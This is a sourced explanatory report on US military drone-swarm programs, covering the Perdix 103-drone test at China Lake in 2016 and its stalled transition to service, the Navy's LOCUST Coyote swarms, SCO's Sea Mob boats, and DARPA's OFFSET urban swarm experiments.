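# Perdix and later US military drone-swarm programs: LOCUST, OFFSET and Replicator

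## How Perdix worked and what the 2016 test showed

Perdix is a propeller-driven drone, small enough to hold in one hand, that fighter jets can release in flight from their decoy-flare dispensers. In October 2016, three US Navy jets released 103 of them over China Lake, a test range in the California desert, and the drones gathered in the air and flew as a group. The Pentagon's small Strategic Capabilities Office (SCO) sponsored the test. Three other US programs worked on related problems. The Navy's LOCUST, already under way in 2016, dealt with launching and flying a swarm. OFFSET, from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, dealt with commanding one. Replicator, a 2023 initiative, aimed to buy drones in large numbers.

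In this report, a swarm is a group of drones that coordinate among themselves and adjust when some drop out. A group in which each drone has its own pilot is not a swarm, nor is a group flying preset paths, even if it looks like one from the ground.

The case for swarms starts from the weaknesses of the drones the United States already had. Each Predator or Reaper needs its own remote pilot. They are also cheap to destroy relative to their price: according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon's new drone swarm heralds a future of autonomous war machines*, a few missiles at $45,000 each can bring down an $18 million Reaper. Spending the same missile on one tiny drone is a poor trade when 102 others are still flying the mission. Peter W. Singer, who wrote the book *Wired for War*, told Vice that engineers can either put all the intelligence into one machine or build many simple machines that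 are intelligent as a network, as ants are.

### The office behind the drone

Ash Carter created SCO in 2012, when he was deputy secretary of defense, to "reimagine" systems the military already owned, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The office had a few dozen staff. Its director, the physicist William Roper, believed the Pentagon could gain new capabilities quickly by combining existing technology in new ways. Defence Industries' *Strategic Capabilities Office Focused On Autonomy For USAF, Marines* (2016) gave SCO's horizon as three or four years, compared with ten for DARPA, and quoted Roper as saying that every SCO project had a partner in one of the services.

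The partner mattered because SCO, after demonstrating a prototype, tried to hand it to a service that would pay for it and use it, a step that Pentagon officials call transition. A prototype is most secure in a program of record, an acquisition program with its own line in the defense budget and a service responsible for it. When the Department of Defense announced the China Lake test in January 2017, it said that SCO was already working with the services to move Perdix into existing programs of record.

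### From a student project to the sixth generation

The Perdix airframe began as a weather instrument. Tao recalled in *The 550 mph Firefly* that between 2010 and 2012, students at Beaver Works, a joint venture of MIT and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, took a commission for a small drone that would be used once and not recovered. A full-size aircraft would release it at 30,000 feet, and it would then fly an hour-long environmental monitoring mission by itself. The students named it Locust, but it is unrelated to the Navy's LOCUST program.

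The preferred launcher, a flare dispenser, determined nearly everything else about the design. *Design and Development of a High-Altitude, In-Flight-Deployable Micro-UAV* (Tao and Hansman, 2012) described an aircraft that folded into a standard flare cartridge of 7.1 by 2.4 by 1.9 inches. It weighed 220 grams, had a wingspan of 11.8 inches and had to withstand an ejection at 300 times the force of gravity. According to Lemelson-MIT's *Tony Tao*, after Tao finished his master's thesis on the aircraft, work on it continued at Lincoln Laboratory, a research center that MIT runs for the Defense Department.

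The laboratory took up the design in 2013. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *2016 Annual Report* (2016), its engineers added miniature avionics, an air-launch system, communications, autonomy algorithms and modular payloads. So the laboratory added most of what made Perdix a military swarm to the students' folding body. The shape barely changed. The Strategic Capabilities Office's *Perdix Fact Sheet* gives the same 11.8-inch wingspan, a 6.5-inch body and a 2.6-inch propeller. The weight had risen to 290 grams. Endurance was "over 20 minutes" and airspeed was above 40 to 60 knots.

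SCO was proudest of the parts list. Every component had a part number that anyone could order, Roper told reporters in September 2016, and a 3D-printed shell from Lincoln Laboratory held them together. He acknowledged in Defense One's *These Swarming Drones Launch from a Fighter Jet's Flare Dispensers* that the Pentagon could have built a better version of each component, but he argued that the smartphone industry would keep improving the commercial ones at its own expense. A new generation of Perdix appeared every six or seven months. The sixth, which flew at China Lake, had an improved canister and an injection-molded fuselage instead of a printed one, which suits mass production. SCO was already designing a seventh.

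### What happens in a release

No single public document walks through the whole sequence, but the pieces fit together as follows.

1. **In the dispenser.** The folded drone sits in a canister in a slot made for a flare. About 3,000 American fighters have such dispensers, by Vice's count, so in principle any of them could carry Perdix. The slot has no temperature control, and the drone gets very cold.
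2. **Ejection.** The dispenser fires the canister into the airstream. Its carbon-fiber wall shields the drone from winds of several hundred meters per second.
3. **Slowing down.** In the 2015 trials the canister descended on a parachute before it opened. The student version used a streamer instead. Tao and Hansman (2016), in *Development of an In-Flight-Deployable Micro-UAV*, put the speed at which the case opened at about 40 meters per second.
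4. **Unfolding and start-up.** The wings swing out and the motor starts. The onboard computer has to boot cold, during the fall, and work out which way up the aircraft is.
5. **Self-calibration.** Commercial parts vary, so no two drones weigh or handle quite the same. The software estimates how its own aircraft deviates from the norm and corrects for it.
6. **Joining the group.** The drone opens radio links to the others, and together they divide up the mission.

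Roper said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Perdix Program Could be DOD's Pathfinder to Progressive Projects* that he worried more about the first four steps than about the swarming. His team could test swarm software cheaply by mounting drones on poles or launching them from the ground. Getting the drones to survive the release was harder. The cold destroyed many early drones, and the team never heard from others.

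Claims about how harsh those conditions were vary considerably. Roper cited minus 20 or minus 30 degrees Fahrenheit on one occasion and minus 40 on another. The Department of Defense said the October test confirmed the design at minus 10 degrees Celsius (14 degrees Fahrenheit), which is much milder. The reported speeds also differ. CBS News' *Preview* said the jets at China Lake flew at almost the speed of sound, while the department's figure was Mach 0.6. The official figures are more modest and are probably the ones to use.

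### One "brain", no leader

Roper called the software "one distributed brain". Each Perdix carries its own processor and radio, broadcasts its position and what it is doing, and adjusts its flight to what it receives from the others. No central computer, in the air or on the ground, works out where each drone should go. In 60 Minutes' *Military Drones*, the CBS broadcast that first showed the test, a group of eight was told to fly down a road. The drones split the job among themselves, exchanging messages many times a second. Roper said the aim was to converge on a "good enough" solution and get moving rather than find the best one.

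Because a Perdix swarm has no leader, it can survive the loss of any one drone. If a drone fails, the others stop receiving its messages and divide its work among themselves. They also adjust to include any drone that joins. SCO called this self-healing. Drones flying preset paths don't adjust this way, so a missing one leaves a gap.

The public record describes the swarm's behaviors but not its algorithm, including how the drones divide a task, what happens when two of them settle on conflicting plans, and how much they can do when messages go missing. According to SCO's fact sheet, every Perdix communicates with every other. Taken literally, that means 28 pairs in a group of eight and 5,253 pairs in a group of 103. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directed Duke University's robotics program, said in Smithsonian magazine's *Drones Swarm Like Gnats in Navy Video* that swarms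 have no theoretical size limit but are limited in practice by bandwidth.

People still chose the mission. SCO compared the operator to a coach who calls "plays", such as surveying a field, and leaves the team to run them. SCO argued that the swarm was predictable without anyone steering it because the drones could not change the play. "Predictable" must mean that the group's behavior was predictable, not each drone's path. A CBS producer who spent days trying to film single drones said in CBS News' *Capturing the swarm* that even the technicians could not control where the drones went.

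Roper also stressed that humans would "always be in the loop" in the department's future battle network. The phrase usually suggests a machine that waits for a person's approval before it acts, but once a person had set the task, the Perdix drones made every decision about movement themselves. The Pentagon directive that 60 Minutes quoted is looser, requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the program this meant that only humans would make life-or-death decisions. Perdix did not test that promise, because the drones decided only where to fly.

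### The trials before China Lake

Perdix very likely first flew from a military aircraft in September 2014, because both organizations that ran the program, SCO and Lincoln Laboratory, give that date. They say the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base, California, dropped drones from F-16 flare canisters that month. Defense One's *DoD ramps micro-drones after successful 'swarm' test* (2017) also counted China Lake as the third test in a series that began in September 2014. However, Air & Space Forces Magazine put the Edwards test in 2015, and Vice described an Alaskan flight in June 2015 as the first military test.

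The second trial took place in 2015 at Northern Edge, a US Pacific Command exercise in Alaska, where F-16s and F/A-18s released the drones. SCO's fact sheet dates the flights to September, but that looks wrong, because Motherboard described a mid-June release and a March 2016 Washington Post report, reposted by SOFREP, placed the experiment "last summer". The number of flights is harder to settle, since SCO reported 90 missions and Vice reported 72 launches. They may have been counting different things, but no public account reconciles the two figures.

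The largest group flown in Alaska had 20 drones. SCO said the missions there included surveillance over land and sea, but did not say what sensors the drones carried or what they found. Roper valued the exercise mostly because the team could fly a mission, hear what the users thought, change the software and fly again the next day. By September 2016, Perdix had made more than 500 flights, about 300 of them launched from aircraft. The China Lake test brought the total to more than 670.

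### The test of October 2016

The Navy called the 2016 test a graduation exercise. NAVAIR's *'60 Minutes' showcases work at China Lake* dates it to 25 October, but most sources, including the copy of the Pentagon's video at The Black Vault, an online archive of government records, give 26 October. Alex Ordway, the Navy's test engineer for Perdix, said it was more than three times larger than any known swarm launch from air or ground. The Department of Defense more cautiously called it "one of the world's largest".

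Three F/A-18 Super Hornets released the drones, which then formed up and moved through a series of waypoints. Tech Briefs' *Swarm of 'Perdix' Military Drones* described the flight as formation exercises that mimicked a surveillance mission. The flight ended with the whole swarm circling a point on the ground, according to Gallagher's *DOD successfully tests terrifying swarm of 104 micro-drones* (2017).

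Gallagher's 104 matches the number someone called out on camera during the release, but every official document has 103. Roper later said that "upwards of 90 percent" of the drones survived deployment, so the swarm that flew was slightly smaller than either figure. If 103 left the jets, between 93 and 103 were working afterwards. Any drone that did not respond within 60 seconds got a kill signal from the ground, but SCO has not said how many drones received one.

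During the flight, the team deliberately removed drones from the group to test whether the others would detect the loss and relay it to each other. The team then returned drones to test whether the others would recognize them and assign them tasks again. These tests, which are not obvious in the video, are better evidence of swarming than the footage of drones circling a point, because drones on preset paths could also circle a point but would fail the tests. Roper called the ability to work as a team without step-by-step instructions the real objective at China Lake, and said "check the box for that".

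Roper said so about eight months later, while his team was still going through the data. He gave no figures, such as how long the swarm took to close a gap or how often it failed to. The central result therefore rests on the word of the official whose office ran the program, and outsiders cannot check it. There is no particular reason to doubt him, since he had the data and openly said that earlier versions had done worse.

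Roper also said that the team wrote the software for the day's last maneuver at China Lake, after seeing a need for it on site, and loaded it onto the drones within hours. If Gallagher has the order of events right, this maneuver was probably the circle. Roper said he knew of no other system whose software people could change in the field like that. This is a real advantage if a swarm needs a new maneuver during a war, but the engineers who made the change had built Perdix, so the test did not show that a squadron could reprogram it as quickly.

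The War Zone's *60 Minutes Does an Infomercial On Drone Swarms For The Pentagon* described the broadcast as more promotion than journalism. That fits the tone, but SCO let the cameras in before anyone knew how the release would go. Roper admitted on air that the idea had at first sounded horrible to him because he did not want to fail on film.

The bigger limits lie in what SCO chose to test. 60 Minutes described Perdix as a decoy, a radar jammer and a spy plane with a cell phone camera, but the October flight demonstrated none of these jobs. In mid-2017 Roper said that his team could now "start thinking about payloads". The published accounts also do not report any attempt to jam the drones, which is an important gap because the swarm coordinates by radio. Popular Science presumed that, under jamming, the swarm could continue through a preset list of objectives after losing contact with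 its operator. Even if that is right, an enemy could also jam the links among the drones, and it is unclear whether they could then still act as a swarm.

The China Lake test also involved no air defenses. At its listed speed and endurance, a Perdix covers roughly 13 to 20 nautical miles under power, plus any distance it gains by gliding down from altitude. A fighter would have to carry the drones to within about that distance of the target. If the target were well defended, the fighter would then be within range of the air defenses that the swarm was supposed to help against.

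## What happened to Perdix after the test

On 8 September 2016, a month before the China Lake flight, Roper said he would judge in about a year whether Perdix was "ready for transition to the Air Force", according to Defense Daily's *DoD Office Amassing Flight Tests Of Expendable Micro UAV*. He meant the end of fiscal year 2017, which fell on 30 September 2017. Nicholas (2016), in *William Roper*, gave a firmer summary of another report from the same day, writing that the Pentagon would mature Perdix as a surveillance drone and transfer it to the Air Force by that date. Roper's own words didn't commit SCO to a transfer, so the deadline was probably for deciding whether to make one.

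He said that no tactical aircraft in the inventory could release a small, expendable, low-flying surveillance drone, and he thought Perdix could fill that gap. The Marine Corps was also a possible customer. Adams (2016) reported in *Pentagon's SCO Experiments With Autonomous Tech For Air Force, Marine Corps* that SCO intended its work on autonomy for both the Air Force and the Marine Corps.

### Interested services, but no buyer

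SCO mostly did not ask its service partners for money. Roper said in Defence Industries that the aim was to "burn down the risk" of an idea that a service liked but thought too risky for its budget. A service can therefore show interest early on while committing little or no money. It faces a harder choice at transition, when it has to find room for the drone in its own budget.

Besides the plan to move Perdix into existing programs of record, the Department of Defense announced in January 2017 that SCO was working with DIUx to find companies that could accurately copy the Lincoln Laboratory design instead of proposing their own. DIUx, renamed DIU in 2018, is the Pentagon unit that buys from commercial technology firms. The goal was to produce Perdix "at scale in batches of up to 1,000", but the department did not announce an order, a manufacturer or a price.

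The plan to use existing programs would have avoided the work of starting a new one for Perdix. It would also make any later purchase hard to spot, because the drones could appear in the budget under the name of whatever program had absorbed them.

By mid-2017, with Roper's deadline a few months away, the services still had not decided what they wanted from the drone. Roper told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he did not ask partners to "sign their name on the line" before they knew what they were signing up for. The Marine Corps, the Air Force, the Navy and special operations forces were all interested by then. The wider interest may have made agreement harder, since each service could want something different. Roper liked the idea of a marine throwing a Perdix out of the back of a moving airplane, a different launch method from firing one out of a fighter's flare dispenser.

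Roper also hoped the service that eventually owned Perdix would take the unusual approach of buying the drones in small batches and continually improving them, rather than ordering 100,000 and leaving them on a shelf for ten years. This makes sense for a drone made of commercial parts, because a large stockpile would soon be out of date, and batches of up to 1,000 would suit it well.

Perdix's rapid redesign cycle fits badly with the way the services get their money. The Pentagon normally sends Congress its budget request about eight months before the fiscal year begins, and a new generation of Perdix had been appearing every six or seven months. A service would have been asking for money to buy a version that SCO was about to replace or had already replaced.

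### What the budget books show

SCO's yearly budget justification books describe for Congress what each project will do and cost. The first to mention a new Perdix is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017), published that May. It does not give the cost of the China Lake test.

SCO had put its swarm demonstrations inside a project called MALD-X. The rest of the project was an upgrade of the Miniature Air-Launched Decoy, an expendable aircraft that imitates a larger one on enemy radar. MALD-X had $27.4 million in fiscal 2016 and $26.2 million in fiscal 2017. The plans for 2017 included a "large air-dropped micro-UAV swarm demonstration" (UAV means unmanned aerial vehicle). This is almost certainly the China Lake test, which took place in the first month of that fiscal year, although the budget book still listed it as a plan seven months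 later. The cost tables list Lincoln Laboratory and two Navy centers as doing the work but don't divide the money between swarm and decoy, so the cost of the 103-drone flight can't be calculated from the $26.2 million total.

The same book opened a separate line called "Perdix Gen 7". SCO wanted the seventh generation to fly for longer and process more data on board, with a focus on surveillance. It was also to work with several kinds of host aircraft. The following year's book, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018), came out in February 2018 and carried the line forward. Together the two books give this plan:

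| Fiscal year | Amount | Status in February 2018 | Planned work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1.6 million | Funded, with an award date of June 2017 | Set limits for speed, endurance and stability; develop image processing; analyze the battery and power train |
| 2018 | $7.0 million | Requested | Finish the baseline design; start building the drone; test its power source |
| 2019 | $10.927 million | Requested | Make the first test flights; begin fitting the drone to aircraft; begin planning a final demonstration |

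Only the $1.6 million had moved past the request stage. The Pentagon had requested the other $17.9 million, but Congress may not have provided it, and SCO may not have spent it.

In the 2017 book, the Pentagon asked for an extra $1.6 million in fiscal 2017 and an extra $7.0 million in fiscal 2018 "to address emergency warfighting readiness requirements". Perdix Gen 7 is the only project whose funding matches both figures, so the extra money was almost certainly for Perdix. The wording probably came from a broader request for more defense money that year. It is not a sign that troops urgently needed the drone, since SCO did not plan to fly the new version until fiscal 2019.

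Gen 7 was meant to give the drones a practical use, which the China Lake test had not done. Engineers were to develop a way for each drone to collect images, process them and send them to the aircraft that had released it. Roper had told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the seventh generation might include software that teaches itself, but he would not say what it would learn. Neither budget book mentions swarming in its description of Gen 7, possibly because SCO planned to reuse the China Lake software. The money was for a better aircraft and a working camera system.

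The description in the 2018 book no longer mentions the focus on surveillance or the several host aircraft. SCO was probably being cautious about how much it published, rather than changing its mind about the project. It cut similar details from other projects in the same book, including what one sensor project was supposed to detect.

Both books list Gen 7 as in development from the last quarter of fiscal 2017 to the last quarter of fiscal 2020, a little over three years and far longer than earlier generations had taken. Some of the extra time must reflect a harder task, since SCO was now designing a surveillance drone for other people to use and not only a test vehicle for its own engineers. Even so, the rapid upgrades that Roper had presented as the program's great strength had given way to something closer to an ordinary development schedule. He had also expected an Air Force decision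 by September 2017, but that date passed without any visible result. Five months later, SCO was asking for money to allow a "smooth transition of capability" but named no service that would receive the capability.

By 2018, DIUx's search for manufacturers had not produced a builder for Gen 7, the new version. The Pentagon had listed the Gen 7 contractor as still to be determined in 2017, and by 2018 it had assigned the work to a federally funded research and development center, a type of nonprofit laboratory that works mainly for the government. Lincoln Laboratory is one such center and the obvious candidate, although the book does not name it. A company could still have made copies of the sixth generation under a separate contract.

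Perdix was also a very small part of SCO's work. Inside Defense reported that SCO asked for nearly $1.5 billion for fiscal 2019, the second-largest unclassified pot of research and development money in the Pentagon's new budget. Gen 7 would have received less than 1 percent of that. Only two of the 24 development projects in the main part of the request were smaller.

One of the larger ones, Hornet's Nest, may have been a rival to Perdix. SCO wanted $28.4 million for this multi-mission drone, which both aircraft and ground systems could launch, and planned to choose the design through a fly-off between competing drones. The public descriptions do not give its size or mention Perdix, so it may have been for different jobs. But a service that wanted a small air-launched drone in 2018 could reasonably have waited to see how Hornet's Nest turned out.

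### Sea Mob, SCO's swarming boats

SCO could be much more specific about a handover once it had arranged one. In Sea Mob, its other swarm project, SCO was developing uncrewed boats that shared a picture of their surroundings and planned their movements together. The Office of the Secretary of Defense listed $20.2 million for Sea Mob in fiscal 2016 and $18.1 million in 2017, and requested $10.2 million for 2018.

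In 2016 the team converted a rigid inflatable boat to run by itself and sent it on a long-distance trip. It also converted a second vessel to carry supplies from ship to shore. The next step was to have several boats carry out a tactical mission together. For 2018, SCO planned both exercises against realistic targets and a targeting system that kept a person in the loop. It also planned to finish technical data packages, the drawings and documents that another organization needs to build and maintain a system.

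According to the 2018 book, Sea Mob would meet all its development goals that year and pass to the Marine Corps and the Navy in fiscal 2019. SCO requested no more money for it after 2018. Sea Mob therefore had named recipients, a date and the paperwork for a handover, whereas Perdix Gen 7 had none that were public. The book gives only the plan, so it doesn't show whether either service actually took the boats or their software.

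Part of the difference may be that Perdix would have required more change from its new owner. Sea Mob's main product was a kit that made boats autonomous, and the Navy and Marine Corps already had boats and people who knew how to run and repair them. To adopt Perdix, a service would have had to start using a new kind of disposable aircraft and, if Roper got what he wanted, change how it bought them.

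### Did Perdix enter service?

Perdix had very probably not entered service by February 2018. To enter service, the drones would have needed a military service to own them, train people to use them and pay for replacements, not just borrow a few for a squadron trial. In mid-2017, Roper was still waiting for the services to decide what they wanted. The next February, the seventh generation had yet to fly, and SCO was planning two and a half more years of development. SCO could have quietly handed over the sixth generation between those dates, but it would be strange for it not to mention this in the budget book it used to ask Congress for more Perdix money.

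Neither the 2018 book nor Roper's interviews can settle what happened afterwards. The plan in the book could have succeeded, or it could have ended early because Congress withheld the money, the drone performed badly or no service wanted it. The best sources to check are SCO's budget books for fiscal 2020 and later, which should show whether the Gen 7 line survived, and the services' own procurement books, where a purchase might appear under another program's name.

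Two developments at SCO could have affected Perdix, though it is unclear whether either did. Roper left the office in early 2018 to run acquisition for the Air Force, the service he had once expected to take Perdix. The move put him in a position to support the drone there, but it also removed its main advocate from the office that was funding it. In 2019 there was also a dispute over where SCO belonged in the Pentagon. The office was not short of money at the time. The American Institute of Physics reported that the department wanted roughly level funding for SCO in fiscal 2020, after it had grown into a $1.4 billion program, but that total indicates little about the funding for Perdix, one of its smallest projects.

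Secrecy makes it even harder to rule out that Perdix was fielded. The Office of the Secretary of Defense noted that detailed plans and specific applications for SCO's projects were available only at a higher level of classification. Roper also believed that new technology worked best as a surprise, and he refused to discuss most of the missions he had in mind for Perdix. A service could therefore have adopted the drone, or something derived from it, without announcing it, but that possibility is not evidence that one did. The latest version in the public plans is a seventh generation, which was in development and had no named buyer.

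## The Navy's LOCUST and DARPA's OFFSET

The Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funds new technology for the Navy and Marine Corps, announced LOCUST (Low-Cost UAV Swarming Technology) in April 2015, eighteen months before the Perdix test at China Lake. According to FlightGlobal, the program grew out of simulations in which swarms of small boats attacked a Navy destroyer in port. The destroyer's Aegis combat system is good at stopping aircraft and missiles, but the boats often got through. The Navy wanted a response that cost as little as the threat.

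ONR chose the Coyote, a drone older than the program. Advanced Ceramics Research, a Tucson company that began by making ceramics for mining drills, developed it after the Navy approached the company. The drone had to fit the tubes that patrol aircraft and helicopters use to drop sonobuoys, floating devices that listen for submarines. BAE Systems later bought the company, and Raytheon took it over in 2015. Defense One's *Day of the LOCUST* (2015) gave the Coyote's weight as 12 to 14 pounds, roughly twenty times that of a Perdix, its cruising speed as 60 knots and its ceiling as 20,000 feet.

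A drone that survives ejection from an aircraft can also launch from a tube on a ship or truck. ONR's launcher was a bank of tubes, each holding one folded Coyote whose wings opened after launch, according to The Engineer. The goal was to have 30 drones in the air within a minute.

How the drones coordinated is less clear. The Office of Naval Research's *LOCUST* (2015) attributed their collaboration to information they shared in flight, but did not describe the messages. FlightGlobal reported that the Coyote needed new software to manage the swarm centrally, giving each drone a role and changing the roles as circumstances changed. Central management would distinguish it from Perdix, which has no leader. Neither account specifies whether the central manager was on the ground or aboard one of the drones, so it is hard to tell how the swarm would cope with losing it. In either case, a person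 watched the flight and could take control.

### The LOCUST tests

ONR held its first demonstrations in March and April 2015. One involved launching Coyotes that could carry different payloads. In another, nine drones synchronized themselves and flew in formation.

The large test took place in June 2016 at Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona. Seck (2016), in *Navy to Demo Swarming Drones at Sea in July*, reported that 31 Coyotes left their tubes in about 40 seconds and then flew a series of formations and maneuvers. FlightGlobal counted 30, of which 25 had flown before. The published accounts don't mention a check like the one at China Lake, where the team removed drones to see whether the others would detect the loss. The Yuma test is therefore good evidence that the launcher worked and that the drones could fly in formation, but weaker evidence that the group could adjust to losses.

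Each Coyote cost $15,000, so a swarm of 30 cost about $450,000, less than half the price of one of Raytheon's more expensive missiles. ONR hoped to get the unit price down to $10,000 or less. In the meantime, it recovered the drones whenever it could, although they were meant to be expendable.

ONR planned to repeat the test at sea in late July 2016. Seck reported that the drones would launch from the experimental ship Sea Fighter off the East Coast, while FlightGlobal gave the location as the Gulf of Mexico. Raytheon's John Hobday later said that two demonstrations in 2016 had met all their objectives. The second was presumably the sea trial, but he didn't say where it took place or how many drones it used.

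### What the Navy and the Army bought

The next step was to make the Coyote cheap enough to throw away. In 2018 ONR gave Raytheon a $29.7 million contract for a LOCUST "Innovative Naval Prototype", with work due to finish in January 2020, according to AFCEA's *Raytheon Investigating Low Cost UAV Swarming Technology for the Navy*. SAM Daily's *FY18 Long Range Broad Agency Announcement* (2018) records a further LOCUST award of $706,214 to Raytheon.

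According to FlightGlobal, this second phase aimed to show that Raytheon could build hundreds of thousands of Coyotes at a low price. Workers were still laying up each wing by hand from dozens of layers, and Raytheon wanted to mold the wings instead. The Perdix team had also turned to molding.

A third contract, in February 2021, moved from swarm research toward a weapon. It paid Raytheon $32.9 million to launch the Coyote Block 3 from uncrewed boats and an uncrewed submarine, for surveillance and precision strikes. According to the Pentagon announcement reproduced by HigherGov, the demonstrations would build on earlier work that included "the Innovative Naval Prototype". That phrase almost certainly refers to LOCUST, and it is the clearest evidence that the program led to later work. The War Zone interpreted the contract as a plan to launch swarms from these vessels.

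All of these Navy contracts paid for development. The 2018 contract used research money, and the 2021 announcement set a goal of "operational launch capability" but did not order drones for the fleet. The contracts are not evidence that LOCUST became a program of record. Air Force Special Operations Command also paid for a version that an AC-130 gunship could release to inspect a target, so the gunship would not have to fly low over it.

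The Army adopted the Coyote, the drone that LOCUST used. *Coyote Block 3NK demonstrates swarming drone defeat* (Hughes, 2021) described the Block 1 as already in operational service with the Army and reported a test in which a reusable Block 3 variant defeated ten drones of different sizes. "NK" stands for non-kinetic, meaning that the aircraft disables its targets without physically striking them. It flew from the Army's own counter-drone system, using the Coyote Block 2 launcher. The article describes a defense against swarms and is not evidence that the Army adopted LOCUST's swarming software.

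No public document shows that LOCUST used Perdix hardware, software or staff. The two programs' drones had separate origins, and Defense One treated the programs as separate in September 2016, when both were active.

### Why one person cannot steer 250 robots

LOCUST's operator could mostly watch, because the drones had a fairly simple job in open sky. DARPA started OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) in 2017 with the harder goal of letting a small infantry unit send up to 250 flying and driving robots into a city. Timothy Chung, the program manager, said he didn't want 100 to 250 soldiers "running around with joysticks in their hands, heads down".

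Researchers have a simple formula for the problem, which Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, used to explain the design of Northrop Grumman's OFFSET system. The number of robots one person can handle, called fan-out, is:

(neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long it takes to give it instructions. If each robot can work alone for 50 seconds and takes 5 seconds to instruct, one person can handle 11 of them, consistent with earlier experiments that found a limit of eight to twelve. To handle 150 at the same 5 seconds each, one person would need robots that can work alone for more than 12 minutes, by which time many small drones need a new battery.

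An operator can control more robots by instructing them as a group instead of one at a time. If a single order reaches 50 robots, the operator spends very little time on each. For OFFSET, DARPA therefore asked for a library of swarm tactics, such as surrounding a building or searching an area, and an interface through which one person could call them up.

This resembles the "plays" that SCO's operators called for Perdix, but Taranta and colleagues trace it to other sources. They cite swarm experiments at the Naval Postgraduate School and Playbook, a control system described in 2000 that also borrowed the idea of a sports team's plays. They also name a direct predecessor of OFFSET, an earlier project of Chung's in which two people controlled 50 drones. Neither their paper nor the Raytheon team's main paper on operator workload reports any hardware, software or staff from Perdix. Raytheon's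 subsidiary BBN Technologies worked on OFFSET while Raytheon held the LOCUST contract, as Naval Today's *Raytheon gets $29m for work on US Navy LOCUST UAV prototype* pointed out, but this connection is not evidence that the two programs shared software.

### How OFFSET was put together

DARPA hired two teams, one led by Northrop Grumman and the other by Raytheon BBN, to build complete, competing systems. Each had to supply an interface, a virtual test environment, a set of real robots and a way for outsiders to add new tactics. Smaller companies and universities then contributed pieces in short funded projects called sprints.

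Some of the sprints dealt with robots losing contact. Heron Systems wrote software that auctioned tasks among the robots, so that a robot outside the operator's radio range could still take a job through its neighbors. SoarTech's robots searched inside a building together, and some stopped at useful points to relay the others' data outside. In *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), which drew on the third field test, a user marked an area of interest on a tablet. Each robot then kept choosing movements that brought the swarm's coverage closer to what the user had asked for, without anyone dividing up the area.

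The virtual environment made this pace possible. Northrop's detailed simulator could run only about ten robots on one computer, so the team built a cruder one that could run more than 100. This simulator and new software for writing tactics helped cut the time needed to develop a tactic from weeks to hours. Both companies could also mix simulated and real robots in the same mission, which was convenient for testing but makes some of the program's headline numbers harder to interpret.

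### From an order to a robot's task

In one of Northrop's missions at the final field experiment, the commander first wanted the swarm to scout the whole site.

1. The operator drew the plan on a digital map: one area for fixed-wing drones to scan, three for quadcopters, and two zones in the north for ground robots, with routes to reach them. The operator also drew no-go areas around trees that were missing from the map.
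2. Timers set the order. Three fixed-wing drones left at once, the quadcopters followed a minute later and the ground robots a minute after that.
3. The software broke each tactic into jobs for single robots. An "overhead scan", for example, divides its area into regions and sends drones to them with a series of "move-to" commands. A bidding system matched jobs to robots.
4. Each robot then used its own software to work out its position, plan a path and avoid obstacles. Quadcopters with low batteries flew to a recovery point that the operator had marked.

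The operator needed nine tactics and 14 marks on the map to send out every available robot.

Raytheon's system worked in a similar way but relied on a central program called the dispatcher. If the commander pointed at a building and ordered "Surveil", the dispatcher could pick nearby drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. The robots planned their own routes, and a fresh drone could take over from one with a low battery.

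Under a strict definition, these groups were only partly swarms. They adjusted to some losses, but Raytheon's dispatcher made many of the choices that Perdix drones make among themselves. Taranta and colleagues wrote that "multi-robot system" was a more accurate term for Northrop's design.

### Fort Campbell, November 2021

OFFSET's field tests became larger and harder over four years. At Fort Benning, Georgia, in 2019, the robots had to find a target building and form a perimeter around it. DARPA's *Teams Test Swarm Autonomy in Second Major OFFSET Field Experiment* (2019) compared this task to firefighters surrounding a fire. The final experiment took place in November 2021 in a mock town of about 45 buildings at Fort Campbell, on the Kentucky–Tennessee border.

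| | Raytheon BBN | Northrop Grumman |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | Quadcopters and small rovers, about $750 to $3,900 each | 158 quadcopters, 97 rovers and 19 fixed-wing drones |
| Interface | Virtual-reality headset and hand controllers | Sketches on a laptop map, drawn with a mouse |
| Radio network | Cellular, with all messages passing through a base station | Mesh, in which robots can relay messages for each other |
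| Notable result with one operator | 103 different robots used in one shift, some of them simulated | 174 physical robots at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground |

The scenario was a raid on a town where an enemy was developing a biological weapon. Printed codes on walls and boxes stood for enemies, bombs, civilians, medics and clues. Some had Bluetooth transmitters that could "neutralize" a robot that came too close. In one run with 100 Northrop robots, the swarm found about 600 codes in the first 20 minutes. This was a fair test of searching and coordination, but the robots did not have to recognize a real person or bomb. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) acknowledged in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that a system with more recognition errors might be harder to command.

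Northrop's 174 robots are the stronger of the two scale results because all of them were physical and in use at the same time. The number still fell short of the 200-plus that Janes had reported as each company's goal and the 250 that DARPA wanted. Taranta and colleagues blamed logistics for the shortfall. One person directed the robots, with help from about a dozen others. A separate commander made the plan, an engineer monitored the robots' health, and a field officer led eight or nine people who placed, repaired and recovered them.

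The robots were much better at scouting than at raiding. Northrop's ground robots could not reliably enter buildings because of errors in their sensors and position estimates, so the team mostly took part in the mission's first phase, reconnaissance.

Raytheon's worst problems were with its network and launches. On 17 November, cellular faults kept its drones on the ground for most of the first hour and a half. When they took off in gusty wind, some of the oldest and cheapest ones fell. Crowding was a problem even on good days. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown, 2023) describes how hard it was to launch up to 250 vehicles from a small area when GPS could not locate them exactly. Blocked robots tried to find their own way out, and the commander sometimes had to nudge them.

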